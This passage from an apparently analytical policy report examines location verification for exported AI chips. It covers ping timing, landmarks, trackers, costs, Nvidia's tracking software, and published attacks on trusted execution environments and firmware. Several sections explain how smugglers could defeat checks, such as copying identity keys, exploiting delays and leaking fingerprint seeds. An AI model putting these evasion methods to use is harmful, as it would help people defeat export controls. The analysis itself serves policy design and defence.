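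Brass and Aarne's example shows how much can depend on the assumed signal speed. They used real ping times between data centres to model a chip in Tokyo answering a landmark in Osaka. The one-way time was 4.665 ms, which at fibre speed puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, and they concluded that it was implausible for the chip to be in China. At the full speed of light, the limit is 1,400 km, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. The stricter calculation therefore can't rule out Shanghai, even though the chip is in Tokyo. A reply from Shanghai over ordinary internet routes took 24.24 ms each way, so a chip there would fail the check at either speed.

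After trying the stricter calculation on other real ping times, they thought it might fail to confirm a truthfully reported location in more than half of cases. For 100,000 chips, that could mean 50,000 unexplained results, far more than BIS could investigate. The obvious remedy is to put landmarks closer to the chips. If a landmark in Tokyo received a chip's reply within 1 ms, the chip would have to be within 150 km of it, even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light and processing took no time.

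### What more landmarks add

Each landmark's measurement gives a circle on the map, and the chip must lie inside all of them. If landmark $i$ is at position $L_i$ and measures a time $T_i$, the possible positions $x$ are those for which

$$\lVert x-L_i\rVert \le \frac{v\,(T_i-p)}{2}\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Landmarks on different sides of the chip narrow the area most, because neighbouring landmarks produce nearly the same circle. An unsigned design document with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics and gives more detail. In its design, the first landmark passes the chip's network address to others near the chip's claimed location. Each one times about 20 replies and keeps only the fastest, which is closest to the true travel time because congestion can only delay a reply.

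An attacker on the network, like congestion, can delay a reply but not speed it up. Delay makes the circle bigger, which makes it harder to show that the chip is where it should be. Tech Policy Press objects that owners could easily route location pings through proxy networks (computers that forward traffic for someone else), which would fool a system that trusts internet addresses. But a proxy in Singapore can't sign for a chip in China. It has to forward the random number to China and wait for the answer, so the reply reaches the landmark later. This holds only while the secret key stays inside the chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract it.

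Ordinary internet traffic is far slower than light, the limit for any signal, so an attacker can shorten delays by leasing a private line over "dark" fibre, which avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. How much this helps depends on how the landmarks convert delays into distances. The design document suggests that the landmarks, whose positions are known, first ping one another and fit a curve of distance against delay, with about 95% of the measured distances falling below it. They then use this curve, instead of the speed of light, to convert a chip's delay into its maximum distance.

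This calibration gives smaller circles and clears many more chips that are where their owners say they are. But it only describes traffic like that measured by the landmarks, so an owner with a private line could keep a chip well outside the calibrated circle. Calibration would probably work well for finding careless smugglers, but a location claim meant to withstand deception by a state needs the physical limit and nearby landmarks.

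Added delay can also help an attacker if the verifier estimates a chip's most likely position. In 2010 experiments cited by Brass and Aarne, researchers slowed replies to some landmarks more than others and moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. A verifier can defend against this by fixing a time limit and refusing to clear any chip that exceeds it, since added delay then only makes the chip look more suspicious. The design document claims that artificial delay "cannot defeat" its system, which seems right if the system enforces such a limit but is too strong if it estimates the most likely position.

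The landmarks also need protecting, because they are ordinary servers, often rented from cloud companies. Work cited by Brass and Aarne found that an attacker controlling a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated position by about 700 km. A landmark inside China would improve coverage of the region, but Chinese agencies could physically access it.

### How close must a landmark be?

Whether a reply can rule out a country depends on how far the landmark is from that country. Singapore is an easy case because the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 12 ms, it can't be in Hainan, even if the signal travels at the speed of light. A chip in Singapore should easily reply in that time.

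Verifying that a chip is in Taiwan is much harder, because Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast and light covers that distance out and back in under 1.4 ms. To rule out the whole mainland, a landmark in Taipei would have to receive the chip's reply within little more than a millisecond, and signing the reply might take most of that time. A chip moved to Beijing would still be detectable, since the round trip from Taipei takes at least 11 ms. But a chip just across the strait might look the same as one in Taiwan with a slightly slow connection.

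Brass and Aarne estimate that a few dozen landmarks worldwide would be enough if the goal were only to tell whether a chip is in a forbidden country. Africa, Australia, Western Europe and the Americas would need several each, while much of East Asia would need one for each large city or small region.

Finding out where a chip actually is takes far more landmarks. The design document cites studies that came within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. It also says such research has a median error below 100 km, so up to half of the errors may be larger. An error of about 100 km is unimportant in the middle of Brazil, but it could put a chip on the wrong side of a border in Eastern Europe.

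### Satellites, hidden trackers and inspectors

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | A receiver's position, to within about 3–100 m | False signals are cheap, and reception inside data centres is poor |
| Internet address | The network that a machine appears to use | A proxy can make traffic appear to come from elsewhere |
| Ping-based verification | A limit on distance; position estimates to within about 10–1,000 km | The chip must have power and a connection |
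| Hidden shipment tracker | The route of a crate | The tracker stays with the packaging |
| Remote video | What the host shows on camera | The host can stage or fake the scene |
| On-site inspection | The hardware, the building and the people running it | Slow and expensive |

GPS is far more precise than timing, but a receiver cannot verify where civilian GPS signals came from. Brass and Aarne cite two demonstrations of this weakness. In one, researchers faked the signals with about $200 of equipment. In the other, a University of Texas team used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Galileo, the European satellite system, now offers signals that a receiver can authenticate, and the design document suggests using them for data centres near borders. The operator would have to install an antenna and connect it honestly. Authentication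 also does not necessarily stop someone from recording a genuine signal and replaying it elsewhere.

Internet addresses can give investigators leads at almost no cost. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's advanced B300 GPUs at addresses that appeared to be in China. Their operators had left a monitoring tool open to the internet, so anyone could read the chips' model names and unique identifiers. Lava warned that a proxy could have produced the same result and that the finding did not establish an export violation. Nvidia did not deny the finding but called smuggling "a nonfactor". Investigators could next look up the identifiers in sales records and question the first buyer, but only if someone had kept records of individual chips.

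US authorities have hidden location trackers in some chip shipments. Reuters reported the practice in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge of it, according to a summary by the Boston Global Forum, a US think tank. The shipments included chips from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD. A tracker needs no help from the chip or its owner, so it works even when a server is switched off in a crate and can't answer a ping. Trackers would be less useful as a routine measure, because smugglers who expected them would search every box.

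*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) considers remote video as a cheaper substitute for a visit, with an auditor directing someone who carries a camera through the data centre. Avellar warns that the host could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case might well have passed a video inspection. An auditor could make such deception harder by naming a server at random, asking the host to unplug it, and checking that its chips stop responding to the landmarks at that moment.

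### What would it cost?

Brass and Aarne estimate that a landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though they call these figures extremely tentative. At those rates, three dozen landmarks would cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years, which is consistent with their estimate of less than $1 million for a system lasting several years. Even 450 landmarks would cost at most about $2.9 million a year to run. This would be a minor expense for BIS, for which the Trump administration has requested $450 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Avellar.

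Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared pings with physical inspections in a cost-benefit analysis that accompanies their CSET study, *Tracking AI Chips*. According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, they concluded that pings are more cost-effective, and that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. Avellar favors a similar system, in which an odd ping leads to a video check or a visit.

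The conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on how many chips fail the test while in their declared locations. If a weekly check of 100,000 chips wrongly flagged one in a thousand, sending an inspector abroad each time would soon cost more than all the landmarks. The design document proposes flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over several hours or days, which should remove most false flags caused by brief congestion. Repeating the test doesn't help if a data centre's connection always takes a bad route, so someone would have to examine the route once or place a landmark nearby.

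The benefits are harder to quantify. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Location checks would do little about those chips, because their owners have no reason to install an update that reports where the chips are. For chips sold with the function already in place, CNAS (2025) argues that checks would show which devices smugglers had taken and which exporters had handled them. A pattern among the exporters might be more useful than the location of any one chip. If 40 missing chips all passed through the same reseller, BIS could investigate the reseller without finding the chips.

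### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In late 2025, Nvidia was privately demonstrating a version of this system, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The software estimates a chip's location from its response times to Nvidia's servers. The customer installs an agent, a small background program that collects readings from the GPUs. Nvidia said the agent monitored the "health, integrity and inventory" of a customer's chips. The software relies on security functions built into the chips, and Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell generation while looking for ways to support older ones. The Decoder describes its accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based location services, which might be enough to tell Malaysia from Germany but is too imprecise to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

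The chips themselves seem to need little change. Brass and Aarne think that the security functions in Nvidia's H100, which predates Blackwell, could probably support location checks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the chips already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update. Even if this is right, we would still know little about how often chips that are where they should be would fail location checks once thousands of customers had put them behind their own firewalls.

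In November 2026, US congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia had told him privately that it could locate its chips to curb smuggling to China (Βλαχάκης, 2026, *NVIDIA*). Nvidia requires neoclouds outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence. This requirement covers cloud companies in Southeast Asia, where many of the alleged smuggling routes ran, but not every other kind of buyer.

It is less clear who sees the results. When Nvidia introduced the software, it described what data-centre operators would be able to see, but not what Nvidia itself would see. Nvidia runs the servers that do the timing, so it can presumably record when each chip responds and how quickly. Now that the software also supports BIS audits, it matters a great deal whether BIS gets those raw times or only a summary from Nvidia or the operator. An auditor with the raw times could redo the calculation with a stricter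 assumed speed and see which chips had stopped responding, whereas one with only a summary would have to rely on companies that earn money from the sale, the same weakness that ruined the inspection in Taiwan. BIS could avoid most of this problem by running a few landmarks of its own.

Monitoring software can also have security flaws. Lava found the B300s through a different Nvidia product, DCGM Exporter, and reported a serious flaw in it that let an outsider crash the monitoring without a password. Nvidia fixed the flaw in a later version, but operators who had not updated were still vulnerable. If someone crashed a similar tool that a regulator relied on, the regulator would see only that the chips had stopped reporting.

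### Chips that a ping cannot find

A chip can't respond to pings while it sits in a crate or a warehouse, which is where most of the alleged diversions took place. The 74 servers from Taiwan apparently never ran at the site the buyer had shown inspectors, so their reply times would not have shown a sudden change. Pings would have helped only if a registry had recorded where each chip was due and when it had to report for the first time. When the deadline passed, someone could have asked Flying Tiger where the servers were. The company might have blamed a delay in fitting out the server room, but an investigator would at least have had a reason to go and look.

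Some lawful data centres are deliberately disconnected from the internet because they handle secret or commercially sensitive work. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points out that the bill would let companies use periodic on-site audits for such sites. This exception is sensible, but it gives smugglers an obvious excuse when chips don't report their location. Exporters would probably have to approve disconnected sites before delivery and inspect them more often than others, or the exception could become the easiest way to evade location checks.

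Bad routing can make a measurement useless even when the chip is connected and responds correctly. Brass and Aarne traced data from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart, crossing parts of Europe twice. They also found that a message took about 356 ms to go from Seoul to Shanghai and back, slightly longer than a round trip from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. In 356 ms, light could reach a point more than 50,000 km away and return, but no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so this measurement could not rule out any location.

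A chip can also go silent for an innocent reason. The design document would require owners to report when they resell or decommission a chip, so that a regulator could tell some innocent silences from suspicious ones. But a dishonest owner could falsely report that a chip on its way to China had been scrapped. The regulator would need some proof, and could perhaps get it by having the owner return the dead chip to the manufacturer, which could check its serial number and identity key.

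A ping also can't detect that a chip in its approved location is being rented to a forbidden customer. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented computing supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute.

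## Can someone who holds a chip fake its identity or location?

A ping check limits how far away the secret key can be, so it limits the chip's distance only while the key stays inside the chip. If an operator copied chip 12's key onto a cheap computer in Singapore and sent the chip to Shenzhen, the computer could sign every random number correctly and on time, and the check would still show chip 12 in Singapore. Adding landmarks would only locate the computer more precisely. Investigators might notice if the real chip also answered from Shenzhen, but its new owner would keep it off the network.

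A remote hacker can only reach the key through software, but the chip's owner can also open the case, attach instruments to the wiring, change the voltage and load old firmware.

### What Nvidia claims

Nvidia protects the keys and data in its data-centre chips with a set of functions called confidential computing, which prevents the operator of a rented machine from reading or altering a customer's job. According to the company's white paper on these functions, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), each GPU has an identity key fused into its silicon and starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. In confidential mode, the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the rest of the server and turns off its debugging port.

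In its white paper, Nvidia promises protection against "basic physical attacks", such as the use of an interposer, a small device inserted into a connection to record the traffic. It puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, along with denial of service, which includes cutting a machine's power or network access. Goodin (2025) writes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that Nvidia, Intel and AMD all exclude physical attacks. That is true of Intel and AMD for the attacks below, but it overstates what Nvidia's white paper excludes. Goodin also quotes a broader claim that Nvidia makes elsewhere, that it protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

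These limits are reasonable for the product Nvidia is selling. A bank that rents GPUs wants to keep its data from the cloud company. It can choose a company with good physical security and a reputation to lose, but a regulator tracking chips cannot choose the operator in the same way.

### Attacks on the processor beside the GPU

The attacks published in 2025 and 2026 mostly target the server's ordinary processor, the CPU. Nvidia's confidential computing needs an Intel or AMD CPU with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the CPU encrypts so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. The CPU uses its own attestation key, separate from the GPU's, to certify the software in that area.

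A server's main memory sits in slots on the motherboard, where an interposer fits easily. The interposer captures only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always produce the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can learn to recognise certain values without decrypting them. If the CPU handles those values while signing, they can reveal the signing key. Intel's early trusted environments used stronger, randomised encryption, but covered only a few hundred megabytes. Server chips may have to encrypt terabytes, and randomising all of that would slow them down badly.

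Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used this weakness in WireTap, an attack on Intel's older SGX environment. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they needed physical access and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics to extract the CPU's attestation key. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that it took them under 45 minutes. A team from Leuven and Birmingham built Battering RAM, an interposer that interferes with memory signals as well as reading them. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros, works on both Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace, and that data-centre maintenance staff are among the people who could install one.

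Both attacks worked on an older type of memory, DDR4. In October 2025 the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers published TEE.fail, which extends WireTap to DDR5, the type in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment built for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The researchers took a key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false reports that passed as genuine. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a data-centre operator already has. Goodin says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says about 15. One version of the device fits in a briefcase, so a bribed technician could carry it into someone else's data centre.

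None of the vendors promised a fix. Intel responded to the first two attacks by saying that its memory encryption was not designed to stop someone with an interposer, and that it would not register the problem as a vulnerability. An integrity feature on newer processors does give some protection against Battering RAM. Intel (2025) kept its position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to Intel's protections, reduce the risk to GPUs. That is sensible advice for a bank choosing a cloud company, but it doesn't help against a dishonest operator, who is in charge of the physical controls.

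A newer attack uses only software. AMD derives a CPU's attestation key partly from a secret seed in the chip and partly from its firmware version, so that a machine with outdated firmware cannot pass as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes BadFuse, which extracts the seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors if the attacker can run his own code on an outdated version of the firmware. With the seed, he can forge a report for any later version. Updating the firmware afterward does not restore trust in a seed he has already extracted, and an owner can keep a machine on old firmware for as long as he likes. Nvidia's white paper lists rollback, the return to older software, among the attacks its own design must withstand.

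Other attacks have little to do with identity. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, passes on a report of two attacks that disturb a graphics card's memory until a program gains full control of the host computer. Researchers demonstrated one on the RTX 3060, a gaming card, and said both would work on an RTX 6000 workstation card. Neither is known to have revealed an attestation key.

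### What TEE.fail did to Nvidia's attestation

TEE.fail also showed how to deceive users of Nvidia's confidential computing without breaking into a GPU. The researchers forged the CPU's report and attached a genuine GPU report from a different computer. The two reports passed the checks together because Nvidia's report does not bind the GPU to the virtual machine that uses it. The researchers then ran two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, with no protection while the checks still passed.

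This is a complete failure for a customer who wanted privacy, but it is less serious for location tracking. A borrowed report carries the identity of the GPU that signed it, so an operator who had moved chip 12 to China could not use chip 40's report in its place if the verifier looked up the identity. He could forward the challenge to chip 12, but the reply would arrive late. The forged CPU report is more serious for any scheme that relies on the CPU to prove that a monitoring program is unaltered, because the operator could alter the program and still show the verifier a clean report.

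Chuang and colleagues recommend that users check whether a server is in a secure place, or accept only particular CPUs known to be in one. Several blockchain services are adopting these remedies. The first is hard to use for chip tracking, because trackers need the attestation to establish the chip's location and so can't use that location to decide whether to trust the attestation. An inspector could confirm the location independently, but would have to visit the site.

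### Has anyone extracted a GPU's own key?

No published attack appears to have extracted an identity key from an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The cheap interposers would probably not help much, because they fit into memory slots and an AI chip's own memory is sealed in the same package as the processor. The key is also fused into the silicon.

Specialist laboratories have better tools. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a survey of hardware attacks, notes that the equipment chipmakers use to find faults can also read out a chip's logic and memory, by cutting into it with an ion beam or by probing it with light. Tee and Happel cite such work on other hardware as their reason for doubting that keys in GPUs are safe. A smuggler, however, wants the chip to work afterwards. An ion beam may ruin the chip whose identity he is copying, so methods that leave the silicon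 working are much more useful to him.

The lack of a published extraction is only moderate evidence that the key is hard to get. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the security of Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary and difficult to inspect. Few university groups can afford to destroy many chips at about $30,000 each. Intelligence agencies can, but they wouldn't publish the results. Any estimate of the cost of extraction also warrants caution, because in the case of TEE.fail, the accepted figure for memory interposers turned out to be about 170 times too high.

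### Seals and enclosures

Tamper-evident hardware shows visible signs of interference, like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers. A numbered seal across a server's lid could reveal that someone had opened the server to fit an interposer, even if the interposer itself left no trace. But a seal reveals tampering only if someone inspects it, and a smuggler can move the whole server without breaking the seal. The inspector also has to recognise a counterfeit seal, which is harder than reading a serial number.

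Tamper-responsive hardware typically wraps its secret keys in a fine mesh of conducting tracks, and a small monitoring circuit erases the keys if anyone cuts the mesh or if the temperature or voltage goes outside set limits. The circuit needs constant power, even during weeks in a crate, so the device carries a battery. O'Gara and colleagues list a secure power source among the components for hardware-enabled mechanisms.

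The US standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, FIPS 140-3, has four levels, and the physical requirements rise with each.

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase secrets if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, and active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

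Vendors have built Level 4 cryptographic cards for decades, so the technique works. However, the standard applies only inside a boundary that the vendor draws, so an approved root of trust inside a GPU would not make the server around it tamper-resistant. Approval also shows only that a laboratory tested the device against a fixed list of requirements, which is less demanding than a year of attacks by a hostile state.

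Wrapping a whole AI server is much harder than wrapping a cryptographic card, which uses perhaps a few tens of watts. One H100 can use 700 watts, and a server with eight of them about 10,000, so the enclosure needs large openings for air or pipes for coolant, and each opening is a place to insert a probe. Technicians also need access to replace fans, power supplies, memory and GPUs when they fail. The designer could leave the fans and power supplies outside the enclosure, but the main memory would have to be inside, because that is where an attacker would install an interposer. Somebody would then need authority to open the enclosure for repairs and restore its keys afterwards, and a smuggler would have good reason to bribe that person.

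False alarms would be expensive too. Suppose, for illustration, that one enclosure in a thousand wrongly erases its keys each year. In a fleet of 12,500 eight-chip servers, that would affect 12 or 13 servers a year, or about 100 chips worth some $3 million. If the vendor could restore the keys after an inspection, the owners would lose some days of work. If it couldn't, honest customers would have good reason to refuse the enclosures.

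Erasing a chip's identity key in response to tampering prevents an operator from copying the key and faking a location, but the chip can still compute. A smuggler who only wants working chips may not mind that they can no longer report. Tamper response therefore needs a rule that sets consequences when a chip stops reporting, such as a prompt inspection or a refusal to sell the owner any more chips.

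A smaller enclosure around a separate tracking module would avoid most of the heat and repair problems. But the operator could then leave the module in Singapore and move the GPU, faking the GPU's location without having to copy a key. To prevent this, the identity has to be built into the same silicon that does the computing, or the module has to continually check that it is attached to the right GPU.

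### Recognising a chip without a key

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Even two H200s from the same production line differ slightly in timing. In each round of their test, the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and each unit records the number it got. The units finish in a slightly different order on each chip, so the recorded numbers together form a fingerprint.

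If each chip had only one fingerprint, its owner could store it and replay it forever. The verifier instead sends a seed, a number that determines which part of each unit races and how long it waits, so each new seed produces a new fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the vendor runs it on a set of secret seeds and stores the resulting fingerprints. Later, the verifier sends an unused seed from this set, times the reply and compares the fingerprint with the stored one.

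Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud marketplace and ran the program on each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and tried to identify which chip had produced the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

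This is a good result for a first test, but the test was small. At the lower end of that interval, 1,500 chips in a fleet of 100,000 could get the wrong identity, and picking one chip out of 100,000 is harder than picking one out of 24. A location check would only need to decide whether a reply fits chip 12, without searching the whole fleet. But it would need a known rate at which other H200s pass as chip 12, and the accuracy figures do not include one. Tee and Happel have not yet shown whether a fingerprint survives shipping, ageing and temperature changes.

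The test's greatest weakness is how long it takes. A run lasts about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than a nearby ping. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to move the chip about 2,900 km further away over fibre without replying late. That is far enough to reach Guangzhou from Singapore. Tee and Happel acknowledge the danger and mention overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed) as one way to gain time. To keep the error below 150 km, the verifier would need to know the fastest possible running time to within 1.5 ms, or about one part in 2,000.

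Separating the two tests would not solve this. A copied key in Singapore could answer a quick signed ping while the real chip in China computed the slow fingerprint and sent the result back through the same computer. A much shorter race would leave less time to exploit, but would probably give a noisier fingerprint. Tee and Happel suggest keeping many different fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an owner who has learned to speed up one cannot be sure which will come next.

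An employee of the verifier could also leak a chip's list of seeds. Weekly checks over five years would use 260 seeds, and registering each one with eight runs, as in the experiment, would take about 100 minutes of the chip's time before sale. With the leaked list, the chip's owner could compute and save all 260 answers in about 13 minutes, then use them to pass the checks after shipping the chip abroad.

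Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested another kind of fingerprint on five rented GPUs, based on how long each processing unit took to reach different parts of the chip's memory. On one card the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, which suggests that it is stable within a single day. The evidence that it identifies individual chips is weaker, because the two chips they told apart perfectly were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The paper relies on earlier work by others for the claim that such methods can distinguish two chips of the same model.

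Alpay and Alpay also used 168 network probes to locate a B200, one of Nvidia's large data-centre chips, within 44 km of its declared site. But the probes timed replies from an open port on the host machine, while the GPU produced its fingerprint separately. A dishonest owner could presumably put an ordinary computer at the declared site to answer the probes and fetch the fingerprint from a GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay say their method is suitable for cooperative hosts and is not tamper-proof.

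### What would evasion cost per chip?

If an attack costs $F$ to develop and $c$ to repeat on each of $N$ chips, the average cost per chip is

$$C = \frac{F}{N} + c.$$

The Taiwanese case gives a rough idea of what a smuggler could pay. At eight chips per server, Flying Tiger's alleged profit was about $36,000 on each of 592 chips. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory could learn to copy GPU keys for $5 million and then do it for $10,000 per chip. The average cost for 592 chips would be about $18,400 per chip, which would still leave plenty of profit. A dealer with only 16 chips would pay more than $320,000 per chip, so he would need a cheaper method.

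Time might limit an attacker more than money would. If copying each key took ten hours, copying the keys of 10,000 chips would take more than 11 years with one set of equipment, or about six months with 23 sets. A state could arrange that, but an ordinary smuggler would struggle to hire enough skilled people, any of whom might inform on the operation.

An attack that works by software alone could cost less per chip. If $c$ fell to $10 and $F$ stayed at $5 million, the average cost per chip over 10,000 chips would be $510, and the work might take days. BadFuse, an attack on AMD's processors, is of this sort because it doesn't require opening each machine. An attack using a stolen vendor signing key would scale in the same way. A defence that forces an attacker to work on chips one at a time can therefore be valuable even if a good laboratory can beat it.

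The verifier's records matter as much as the hardware. The services that TEE.fail threatened would accept any machine with a valid Intel report, so an attacker with one stolen key could pass off any number of machines as genuine. A registry that ties each chip to a particular key would limit a stolen key to one identity. After WireTap, the blockchain service Secret Network stopped admitting new machines and kept a list of those it already trusted. The list made a stolen key much less useful, but anyone who can edit it can let an attacker in.

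| Defence | Attackers it should stop | Attackers it may not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Key fused into the GPU | Ordinary smugglers; hackers without physical access | A laboratory that can read the silicon; anyone with a software flaw that exposes the key |
| Registry with one key per chip | Someone reusing one stolen key for many chips | An insider who can edit the registry |
| Tamper-evident seal | Operators who expect a careful, unannounced inspection | Operators whom nobody inspects; skilled counterfeiters |
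| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Most operators and bribed technicians | A state with spare units to practise on; an insider who authorises repairs; an owner who doesn't mind losing the key |
| Physical fingerprint | Someone with a copied key and a distant chip, if the timing is tight enough | An owner who can speed up the test; an insider who leaks the seeds |

Smugglers will compare these costs with the cost of paying an insider. The two Super Micro managers in Taiwan allegedly gained about $147,000 between them, or roughly $250 per chip. Few smugglers will pay for a laboratory while they can get help at that price.

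## Could chips and firmware be tampered with before delivery, and could rivals trust the same device?

An operator who wants a chip's identity key has to extract it from the silicon, but an employee at the plant that loads the keys might keep a copy. The chip would leave the factory intact, and a cheap computer in Singapore could use the copied key to impersonate it from the first day. Supply-chain tampering can therefore cost far less per chip than attacking a finished chip. It also puts the seller under suspicion, because a buyer in China has reason to worry about what happened to a chip before Nvidia shipped it, even though the US government worries about what happens afterward.

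### Where an alteration could enter

| Stage | Who could make the change | How hard it is to detect | Publicly documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design files | Chip designers; suppliers of design software and ready-made circuit blocks | Very hard, because the finished chip matches its design | Crypto AG, a Swiss firm secretly owned by US and West German intelligence, sold weakened cipher machines |
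| Fabrication | Foundry engineers | Hard: someone must take chips apart and compare images with the design file | None known outside laboratories |
| Packaging | Packaging and test staff | X-rays may show an extra piece of silicon, but small changes are harder to see | Relabelled and counterfeit chips are common; no known case of an added spying circuit |
| Key loading | Staff who run the loading equipment; anyone who can reach stored copies | Nearly impossible from the chip, which a copied key leaves unchanged | In 2011 hackers stole secret data behind RSA's SecurID login tokens |
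| Server assembly and shipping | Assemblers, resellers, freight handlers, intelligence agencies | Moderate, if the inspector has an untouched server for comparison | A leaked document describes US intelligence staff opening and altering network equipment in transit |
| Management controller | Anyone with administrator access or a way around the login | Hard, because altered firmware can report a false version | iLOBleed, malware found in HP servers in 2021, pretended to install updates while blocking them |
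| Firmware updates | Programmers, holders of the signing key, hackers inside the vendor | Hard, because the signature is valid | SolarWinds, 2020 (a software update) |

There may be no known case at a foundry because such tampering is rare, since a foundry caught doing it would lose its customers, or because few people look. In 2023, researchers in Bochum tested the obvious detection method by comparing microscope images of four chips with design files in which colleagues had made 40 small changes. They found 37 of the changes. The three they missed were all on the chip with the finest features, and Nvidia's current AI chips have much finer features than that.

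Comparing a chip with its design file also works only if the design itself contains no deliberate weaknesses. Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments over several decades, and the weaknesses in its rigged machines were part of the design.

A chip that generates its own secret key avoids the risk of a copy of the key being kept at the factory. But someone still has to record the matching public number. An insider could record an ordinary computer's number as chip 12's, and every later check would accept that computer as chip 12. Tracking therefore depends as much on a trustworthy registry at the factory as on good protection inside the chip.

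### The computer that manages the server

A server's management controller is a small separate computer on the motherboard. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off, watch its temperature and install firmware, even when the main processor is off. Malware in the controller can survive even if the operating system is reinstalled.

In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in controller firmware from AMI, which several server makers use. An attacker who could reach the controller over a network could gain administrator rights without a password, then install malicious firmware or damage the server beyond use. AMI released a fix, but each server maker had to adapt it and each customer had to install it. In June the US government's cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting.

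Supermicro's flaws were in the check that its controllers run before accepting new firmware. The company fixed one in January 2025, after Nvidia researchers found it. In September the security firm Binarly reported that it had bypassed the fix, and that another flaw also defeated the controller's root of trust. An attacker with administrator access to the controller could install altered firmware that passed as genuine, without special equipment. Supermicro released further fixes and said it knew of no attacks that used the flaws.

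These weaknesses are not evidence that anyone tampered with Supermicro's servers before delivery. But the need for administrator access does little to protect chip tracking, because a dishonest operator always has that access and a reseller may have it for days before passing the server on. An altered controller could not produce a GPU's signature, but it could cut the GPU's power or give false readings to software that relies on the controller.

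A much more dramatic claim about Supermicro remains unsupported. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese operatives had added tiny spy chips to the company's motherboards during manufacture, and that some of those boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. US and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced an affected board. After eight years, the lack of one is a strong reason to doubt the story, even though the attack it described is technically possible.

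### What signatures and measurements can detect

Signed firmware stops unapproved code from starting, and measured boot keeps a record of what did start. Before each program hands over to the next, it takes the next program's fingerprint and adds it to a protected register. If the register holds $m_{i-1}$ and the next program is $f_i$, the new value is

$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1},\,H(f_i)\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number that changes unpredictably if the file changes. After three programs, $m_3$ depends on all three and on their order. Malicious code in $f_2$ cannot remove its own fingerprint, because $f_1$ recorded it before $f_2$ ran, and no program can set the register back to an earlier value.

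The record covers each program only as it loads, so a hacker who later takes over the running program through a bug leaves $m_3$ unchanged. The verifier also has to trust whoever made the part of the chip that holds the permanent code, because that code takes the first measurement and nothing measures it.

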